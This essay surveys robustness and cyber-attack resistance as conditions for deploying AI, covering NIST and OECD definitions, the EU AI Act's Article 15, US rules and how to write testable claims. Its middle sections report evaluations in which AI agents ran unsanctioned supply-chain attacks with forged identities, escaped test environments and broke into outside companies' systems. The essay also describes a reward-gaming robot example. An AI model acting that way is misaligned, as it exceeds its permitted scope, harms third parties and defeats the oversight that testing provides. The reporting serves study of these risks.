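# Robust performance and resistance to cyber-attack as conditions for deploying AI systems safely

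## What the two conditions are and why deployment depends on them

Robust performance and resistance to cyber-attack are two conditions that regulators, standards bodies and developers commonly set before an AI system goes into use. A robust system keeps an acceptable level of performance when its inputs or operating conditions change. A system that resists cyber-attack keeps working and protects confidential information when someone attacks it. For example, hospital software that reads chest X-rays must still find tumours after the radiology department replaces its scanner, and outsiders must not be able to alter the images, the software or the patient records.

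Engineers of railways and power stations know similar demands. What sets AI systems apart is where their behaviour comes from.

### What a test score measures

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Developers start with a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They feed it examples with known answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses later confirmed by biopsy, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. The language models behind chatbots get most of their training in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the known answer. Nobody writes the rule that the trained model applies, and for a large model nobody can fully reconstruct it from the weights.

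So developers find out what the model does by trying it. They set some examples aside before training, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the right answer and P for the process that produced the examples (one hospital's patients, scanned on one machine, say). The test score is an estimate of

R_P(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) drawn from P

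where the loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The estimate can be very good, but it holds only for P. If the cases in actual use come from a different process Q, the quantity that matters is R_Q(f), and the test puts no limit on it unless somebody can show that Q resembles P in the respects that affect the model.

Distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) introduces the idea with a standard example, the new scanner. An upgraded X-ray machine can change the format or look of the images, though the patients and their diseases stay the same. If a model got 98% of the old machine's images right in testing, it might get 97% or 60% of the new machine's images right. Its test score would be the same in either case, because the test contained no images from the new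 machine. A system can also cause its own shift. A recommendation system's suggestions change people's taste in films, and the changed taste becomes the system's next input.

These failures are often hard to notice because a model given unfamiliar input usually answers in the same format, and with the same apparent confidence, as it does with familiar input.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the relevant terms in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The definitions below paraphrase the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which takes most of them from international standards.

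| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Validation | Confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of one specific intended use |
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to those that people accept as true |
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance across a variety of circumstances |
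| Safe | Not leading, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure | Maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that stop unauthorised access and use |
| Resilient | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, and degrading safely where that is necessary |

NIST's concept of robustness is broader than its one-line definition. It covers uses that nobody anticipated, and NIST says a system in an unexpected setting should at least keep harm to people small. Under that reading, a model that recognises an image as unusual and passes it to a radiologist is behaving robustly, even though it makes no diagnosis.

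### What security protects

Security specialists aim to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability each have a particular meaning for AI. Confidentiality covers the training data, which may include medical records, and the model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Integrity covers the weights, the training data and the inputs. An attacker who plants harmful material in the training data (data poisoning) can change the model's behaviour without accessing the model itself. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. Nolte and colleagues note that the alteration can be so slight that a person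 looking at the image may not see it. Availability, the most familiar of the three, means that the system is working when people need it. Even an accurate triage system is useless while an attacker is keeping it offline.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks any security problem down into an asset, an adversary who wants to obtain or damage it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary a way in. Testers record their assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can do in a threat model. Without one, the claim that a system is secure tells the reader little, because it doesn't specify what kind of adversary the system can resist.

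### The argument for requiring both

A decision to deploy an AI system depends on a claim that it is safe enough. For a learned model, the evidence for that claim comes mostly from tests, whereas reviewers of ordinary software can also read the code. NIST's definition of "safe" includes the words "under defined conditions". If the conditions in use differ from the defined ones, the test results are still accurate for the conditions tested, but they no longer describe the system in use. Distribution shift causes this mismatch, often without anyone intending it, as when a supplier changes a sensor or a flu season brings in older patients. A developer who wants the safety claim to cover such changes has to show that the system still performs well under them.

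Attackers create a harder version of the problem, because they choose the inputs. An average over typical cases tells a defender little about the case an opponent will pick. In place of R_P(f), the quantity of interest becomes

W(f) = average over cases (x, y) from P of the largest loss(f(x'), y) that any x' in A(x) produces

where A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model allows. W can be terrible when R is excellent. Take a model that fails on one input in 10,000. With a million ordinary requests a day it makes about a hundred mistakes, scattered among users who will mostly shrug them off. An attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can submit it ten thousand times and get ten thousand failures. The 99.99% score was correct all along, and it was useless as a guide to this.

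A sensible operator does not rely on the model alone, but adds a filter on its inputs and outputs, a monitor that watches for odd behaviour, and a person who can intervene. These layers help a great deal against accidents, but they have weaknesses of their own. A filter is often another learned model, which can also encounter inputs unlike its training data. A monitor relies on logs, which an intruder may be able to edit, and the person in charge sees only what a screen shows. Lin and colleagues note that safety mechanisms can themselves become targets.

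Relying on layers also assumes that they fail independently. If they do, two barriers that each miss one failure in a hundred will together miss one in 10,000. That assumption may hold for accidents, but it does not hold when an intruder with an administrator's password switches off both barriers.

Both conditions are therefore necessary. The evidence that a system is safe no longer holds if the system is not robust and the world changes, or if it is not secure and someone with the means to attack it chooses to do so.

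### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers argued before the current wave of AI that a system can't be safe unless it is secure. Industries such as rail, nuclear power and offshore oil require a safety case, a structured document that sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines how the outline of a safety case for a small device, such as a medical infusion pump, would have to change to account for attackers.

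The possibility of attack leaves the hazards unchanged, since a pump can still deliver the wrong dose, but it changes the estimate of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident. Engineers can no longer assume what the paper calls a "benevolent threat model". They need evidence for several previously unstated assumptions, such as that nobody tampered with the device between evaluation and delivery, and that leaked design documents would not help an attacker. It is also harder to show that the device will remain safe, because attackers improve and protections weaken with age, which may shorten the equipment's planned life. Bloomfield and colleagues found that a significant part of the case had to deal with security explicitly. Their example was a skeleton built for illustration, so it shows where security enters the reasoning but not how often attacks cause harm. *Security-Informed Safety*,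 a later study of a "smart" industrial device by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, repeats the thesis without qualification.

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, argues that a security problem can defeat a safety argument even though the two kinds of problem are distinct. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on remote software updates and installs one that changes the thresholds at which the car's perception system reacts. The safety argument then fails, even if the list of hazards was complete and the countermeasures were sound.

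Machine-learning researchers approached the subject by studying accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer intended something else. They listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. One problem was robustness to distributional shift, since strategies the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They supported work on security but left it outside the paper. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and defined robustness broadly as withstanding hazards. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, so that methods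 from one field can be used in the other.

Official bodies have since adopted both conditions. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. It does not call "secure and resilient", one of those other characteristics, a necessary condition, but its general remark in the same chapter that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics supports security too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts the two conditions side by side. Under its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The explanatory text counts digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system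 withstands. There should also be means to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm, which is sensible because the other measures will sometimes fail. The European Union has made both conditions a legal duty for high-risk systems in Article 15 of its AI Act.

### Accident and intent

People usually distinguish the two conditions by cause, with robustness covering accidental failures and security covering failures that somebody causes deliberately. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental garbling, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This works well against noise but fails against a forger, who can change the message and attach a fresh checksum. Detecting forgery requires a code that nobody can compute without a secret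 key. The damage to the message might be identical in both cases, but the defences differ because only a forger adapts to them.

A good result on one condition is weak evidence that a system meets the other. A self-driving car may handle ordinary traffic well even though a hacker could take control of it remotely. A medical system may keep its records secure but give biased advice.

Still, the boundary between the two conditions is unclear. Machine-learning researchers study adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, while Nolte and colleagues class them, technically, as part of cybersecurity. Terminology also varies. Some authors put all protection against malicious use under "AI safety". The British government's testing body opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have had to use a single word,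 *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a reviewer who reads about an "anquan problem" may check the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model.

A weakness in either robustness or security can undermine the other. An attacker can exploit a model's known blind spot, and an attack on a vehicle can cause a crash. Improving one property can also harm the other. Training a model on adversarial examples may lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and openness about how a model works helps people debug it but may also help attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues saw the same tension in hardware, where new security controls can interfere with the reliability and availability that the safety case depends on. For example, a login screen on an emergency stop would delay its use. A developer therefore has to test both properties again after changing either.

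### How far the argument reaches

Robustness and security are matters of degree, since no model is robust to every change and no computer is secure against every attacker. NIST treats trustworthiness as a spectrum and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement in the context of use. The two conditions are therefore necessary in the sense that a system needs enough robustness for the changes likely in its setting and enough security against the attackers likely to target it. The levels required will be very different for a film recommender and an infusion pump.

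The argument is also about what a developer can justifiably claim. An insecure system that nobody attacks may run for years without hurting anyone. It would have been safe in that sense, but nobody could justifiably have promised this beforehand. This distinction resolves much of the apparent disagreement over the slogan. Lin and colleagues are willing to call a hackable car safe "under normal conditions", while Bloomfield and colleagues would refuse because they count attackers among the conditions. For anything connected to a public network, Bloomfield and colleagues' view seems better.

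A more serious objection, recorded in a blog post from Imperial College London, is that insecure components need not make a system unsafe if the way engineers deploy them limits what they can do. This is right, and it matters for AI because the model is often the least dependable part. Zhao reports that Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby similarly recommend putting less trust in the AI component and more in independent guards, runtime monitoring and simpler parts whose behaviour engineers can argue for. For example, a ward could be safe even if the model proposing drug doses were quite unreliable, as long as a simple, locked-down device refused any dose outside fixed limits. But that device would then have to work in every circumstance and resist tampering. The two conditions therefore apply to the deployed system as a whole, and how robust and secure the model must be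 depends on the rest of that system.

Robust performance and resistance to cyber-attack are not sufficient for safe deployment. Amodei and colleagues distinguished failures that occur when conditions differ from those in training from failures caused by giving a system the wrong objective, which can do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its cameras. It could do this in any building, at any time of year, without being attacked.

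In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents (models that act through tools, for example by running code) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some safety filters. AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, would do something similar. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. The testers asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

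Astra carried out full supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests. Constantin (2026) relays these figures from AISI's technical report in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The targets were simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the task. Astra typically wrote the code, then invented identities to submit it for review. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as consent, even after noting that no human had written it.

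Clearer instructions made full attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). If AISI chose the scenarios based on those same 50 runs, regression to the mean explains some of the fall but is unlikely to explain most of it. Even 8% is high for an action that the instructions had ruled out.

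AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI says that in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true because they average over different sets of situations. AISI chose a narrow set in which earlier systems had already misbehaved.

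None of these runs involved an outside attacker, and the model did not fail for lack of skill. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs "as required", so whether these runs count as reliability failures depends on what the developer required. A run that includes forged identities and malicious code can still pass if the only requirement was to complete the evaluation. If the developer also required that nothing outside the agreed scope be touched, Astra failed in nearly three runs out of ten.

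## What laws and official frameworks require before release

For some AI systems, the law sets part of the requirements for robustness and security. In the European Union, these are in Article 15 of the AI Act of 2024, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The article binds the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

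### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under the general duty in Article 15(1) of the AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 8 limits providers' discretion over what is appropriate by making them consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Because the state of the art changes, a level that was appropriate at launch may not be appropriate three years later. Article 9 allows some residual risk, meaning what remains after tests and protections, if it is acceptable.

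Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Legislators probably would not have included this requirement if agreed methods had already existed.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity as well, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce any of the three. If the maker of the chest X-ray software had reason to think that a different scanner would reduce accuracy, it would have to warn hospitals in the instructions.

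Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its environment. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The paragraph also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. For example, if a lender's model keeps learning from its own loans, it gets no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an early mistake about some group can become permanent. Providers of systems that go on learning after sale must eliminate or reduce the risk of such bias as far as possible. This duty does not cover models that stop learning at release, though these can change their surroundings too, for instance when applicants rewrite their CVs to suit a hiring system. Nolte and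 colleagues think paragraph 1 may still cover such cases, because the loop can lower accuracy.

Paragraph 5 requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. Unlike paragraph 4, paragraph 5 does not mention organisational measures, such as rules about who may hold an administrator's password.

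### Which systems are high-risk, and how they reach the market

The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including education, employment and law enforcement. Systems that decide university admissions or rate people's creditworthiness are high-risk under this annex, unless the provider documents that a system poses no significant risk of harm. The chest X-ray reader would normally be high-risk as a medical device, but a film recommender would not be high-risk.

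The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and directs the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight as parts of the assessment, along with Article 15. The provider writes technical documentation, runs a quality management system and, if the assessment succeeds, attaches the CE mark.

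Who checks a system depends on its type. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. For Annex I products, the Article 15 check is part of the assessment that product law already requires, so one notified body can examine the X-ray software both as a medical device and as AI.

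Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows official standards. Under the amended Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it also follows official standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. Separately, a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, and meets that law's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

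### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed it.

| Systems | Date from which the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | By 2 August 2028, under the machinery rules |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

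Other systems are exempt if the first unit reaches the market before the relevant date, and they stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. This gives the company a reason to avoid significant changes to an ageing model, even as the job market shifts.

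The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and on national authorities that were not ready. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for AI standards in May 2023 but missed the 30 April 2025 deadline. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the new target was early 2026.

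CEN-CENELEC's standard on cybersecurity specifications for artificial intelligence, prEN 18282, also missed that target and is still a draft. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Its catalogue entry in summer 2026 listed it as not harmonised. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet the January date, providers of Annex III systems will have less than a year to apply the standard.

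The draft turns paragraph 5 of Article 15 into a procedure. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks matter. It then chooses measures against each kind of attack that Article 15 names, tests them and documents the results. The testing clauses cover acceptance criteria and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The draft also fills some gaps in the statute by defining prompt injection and addressing organisational measures. It does not cover ordinary IT security or guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

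There was less guidance to follow on robustness. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international robustness document that Europe had adopted by late 2025 was an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A planned addition to the same series is expected to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

### Is Article 15 too vague?

Nolte and colleagues published their criticism before the delay, but most of it still applies after the amendment. The Act does not define "lifecycle", "consistent" or "robustness", which is a new term in EU legislation. If the X-ray software finds 98% of tumours in January and 95% in June, the text does not make clear whether its performance is consistent. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does define "cybersecurity", but the definition fits Article 15 poorly because it covers protection against both accidental and deliberate harm, whereas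 Article 15 treats accidents as a matter of robustness.

The required levels are also puzzling. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues reconcile them by treating paragraph 4 as the more specific rule. On that reading, the law is stricter about faults than about attacks, since paragraph 5 requires only that a system be "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over their own systems than over what outsiders do. Control is a fair basis for assigning blame, but it is a poor guide to danger because an attacker can make a rare failure happen often.

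Article 15 is also difficult to apply because it regulates whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly tests models. A deployed system has sensors, databases, interfaces and filters as well as a model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component separately and derive the system's performance from the combined results. Combining them is the hard part, because an intruder can make several components fail together.

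Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They argue that "robust" has no usable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which changes. They compare two studies that used similar neural networks to detect disease in images. One, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, tried six kinds of adversarial attack. The other, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained a model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured the change in the same score, the model's ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. But a model could pass the tuberculosis test and still fail against an attacker, or withstand the altered kidney slides and still perform poorly on patients from another country.

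The same comparison supports the main reply to the critics. If two medical image classifiers need such different tests, no legislator can set one figure for medicine, hiring and policing. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) write in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* that EU product law normally sets essential requirements in the statute and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, because that detail changes too often to fix in legislation.

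Schnitzer and colleagues also measured how much the Act leaves open. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and judged that 27 directly address risks specific to AI, 40 prescribe processes and 20 prescribe documents. The count of 27 is approximate, since the four raters all came from one institution and agreed least about this category. Article 15 names particular attacks but treats accuracy and robustness more abstractly. The researchers found no explicit mention of distribution shift, although paragraph 4's reference to faults in the system's "environment" could plausibly cover it.

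The reply is right about statutes, but it works only if the standards contain what the statute omits. The Commission requested concrete, verifiable specifications, including domain-specific ones where relevant, but its own Joint Research Centre has called for a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only when strictly necessary. The cybersecurity draft lets a provider substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. Some latitude is unavoidable, but many providers will still have to choose a threshold themselves and defend it to an assessor.

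### General-purpose models and Article 55

Article 15 does not apply to a language model on its own. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act's preamble lists relevant threats, including accidental leaks, theft of the model and circumvention of its safety measures. Nolte and colleagues doubt that "adequate" differs in meaning from "appropriate" in Article 15, because several language versions of the Act, including the French and German, use the same word for both.

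Article 55 does not explicitly require robustness. The Act gives no reason for this, but Nolte and colleagues suggest that political negotiation may explain it, since the first draft did not cover general-purpose models. Article 15 does require robustness when a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, but many AI agents are not high-risk systems.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This looks like a failure under changed conditions, and neither Article 15 nor Article 55 of the EU AI Act would have required the provider to test for it. Gardhouse and colleagues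 add that accuracy, consistency and robustness are a poor fit for agents, though robustness comes closest to the real concern. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands much more on misuse and cybersecurity than the Act.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. These models need no conformity assessment or CE mark. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

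### Does the Act reach testing before release?

This question may decide the first enforcement cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also reports that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of the models.

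On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Proceedings could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far there has been no finding that either company broke the law.

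Google has disclosed a similar case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Soares writes that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

Their doubts centre on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model goes on the market. Nolte and colleagues note that the exclusion does not cover testing under real-world conditions, but a company could argue that it ran a laboratory test and that the escape was an accident. The Act's definition supports that argument, because it describes real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system complies.

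Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. The preamble gives this some support, since it exempts purely internal use of a company's own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model already on sale would be a simpler case, because its provider's duties under Article 55 continue when the provider runs another test.

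The wording seems to favour the companies when a new model is in a test that was meant to be sealed. That would be awkward, because evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, and the exclusion would then apply when an escape could do unusual harm.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15. NIST's framework, which defines "robust" and "secure", is voluntary. The binding rules come from states and sector regulators.

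California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Article 15 of the EU AI Act refers only to third parties. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

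California sets no minimum level of security. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation if the developer fails to follow it. Developers do not have to show that performance holds up under changed conditions. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That same December, a presidential order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal a state statute.

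Medical devices face much stricter rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale. Since 2023, federal law has also set security conditions for any device that contains software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a list of the device's software components, and evidence that gives "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them.

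For AI medical devices, robustness is covered by the general requirement that manufacturers show a device is safe and effective for its intended use. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that they test AI devices on data that is separate from the training data and representative of the intended patients. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for specified future changes, so that it can retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application. The main change in 2026 was to the FDA's quality requirements for manufacturers rather than its requirements for models. In February, a rule issued in 2024 took effect, basing those quality requirements on the international standard ISO 13485.

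A company that sells the X-ray software in both markets therefore already needs security evidence for the FDA. European medical-device law also imposes cybersecurity duties, and Article 15 will add AI-specific ones from August 2028. Neither system sets a numerical limit on how much accuracy the software may lose when a hospital changes its scanner. The company has to propose a limit, and an FDA reviewer or a notified body then decides whether the evidence supports it.

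## Turning a requirement into a claim that can be tested

Before the maker of the X-ray software can propose a limit on lost accuracy, it has to say what the limit applies to. An experiment can show that one version of the software misses fewer than a stated share of tumours at certain hospitals after a certain change of scanner, but not that the software is "robust" or "secure" in general.

Checklists only partly turn a requirement into a testable claim. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the robustness requirements of Article 15 into seven activities, such as stress testing, monitoring incoming data for changes, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Most of the entries require only that a test or safeguard exists, so a provider could tick all seven without deciding what result would count as a failure.

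### The parts of a claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that an audit should begin with a robustness claim, which then guides the search for a suitable test. The claim names a system and states what the system will do, under which conditions and to what standard. A security claim has the same parts, with an attacker in place of an accidental disturbance. Here are a robustness claim and a security claim for the X-ray software, with invented figures.

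| Part | Robustness claim | Security claim |
|---|---|---|
| System or component | Version 4.2, including the step that resizes images | Version 4.2, including the page where clinics upload images |
| Operating conditions | Adult patients at three named hospitals | Adult patients at outside clinics |
| Behaviour required | Marks tumours larger than 3 cm for a radiologist | Reports healthy lungs as healthy |
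| Disturbance or attacker | The hospitals replace scanner A with scanner B | A dishonest clinic alters images so that insurers pay for needless treatment |
| Measure | Share of confirmed large tumours that the software misses | Share of healthy images that the clinic can turn into a false alarm within 1,000 attempts |
| Acceptance criterion | Under 1%, with 95% confidence | Under 5%, with 95% confidence |

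The choice of system or component matters because a good model can be part of a bad system. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planning software picks that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. Testing the model's predictions would not reveal the delay. In the X-ray software, the resizing step could spoil the new scanner's images before the model receives them.

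The operating conditions should also list what the claim leaves out, such as children. Otherwise a hospital may assume that the evidence covers them.

Developers often treat the required behaviour and the measure of it as the same thing, although the choice of measure can decide whether a system meets the requirement. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a study of summaries that GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, wrote for 100 emergency-department visits. The study found invented information in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but the average potential harm was low. This evidence would refute a claim that the summaries are accurate, but might not refute a claim that they rarely endanger patients.

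A measure also needs a denominator that accounts for the conditions of testing. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against using these reports to rank the companies, since each one chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements per mile than a rival with better software that tests downtown.

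The developer has to set the acceptance criterion before the test. If it already knows that the software misses 2.4% of large tumours, it can easily persuade itself that 3% was acceptable all along. Whether meeting the criterion is enough for release is a separate decision.

### What the auditing study adds

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived from them 43 requirements for any robustness audit. One requires the audit to define its claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances and any exclusions. Others cover data quality, the auditor's independence and when to repeat an assessment.

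They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 71% support. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected models, data and services supplied by other companies. The team added a 44th requirement to cover these, but nobody has rated it.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The respondents' agreement is weak evidence, because few people would object to a statement such as "should check data quality". Only 8% of the people invited replied, and many of them were inexperienced. About 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and more than half were under 25. It is unknown whether two auditors who followed the list would reach the same verdict on the same system. The list is a useful reminder of what to write down, but the better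 reason for starting with a claim is that without one, there is nothing for the test result to support or refute.

### Writing a threat model

For a security claim, testers have to describe an attacker who makes choices. A usable threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources.

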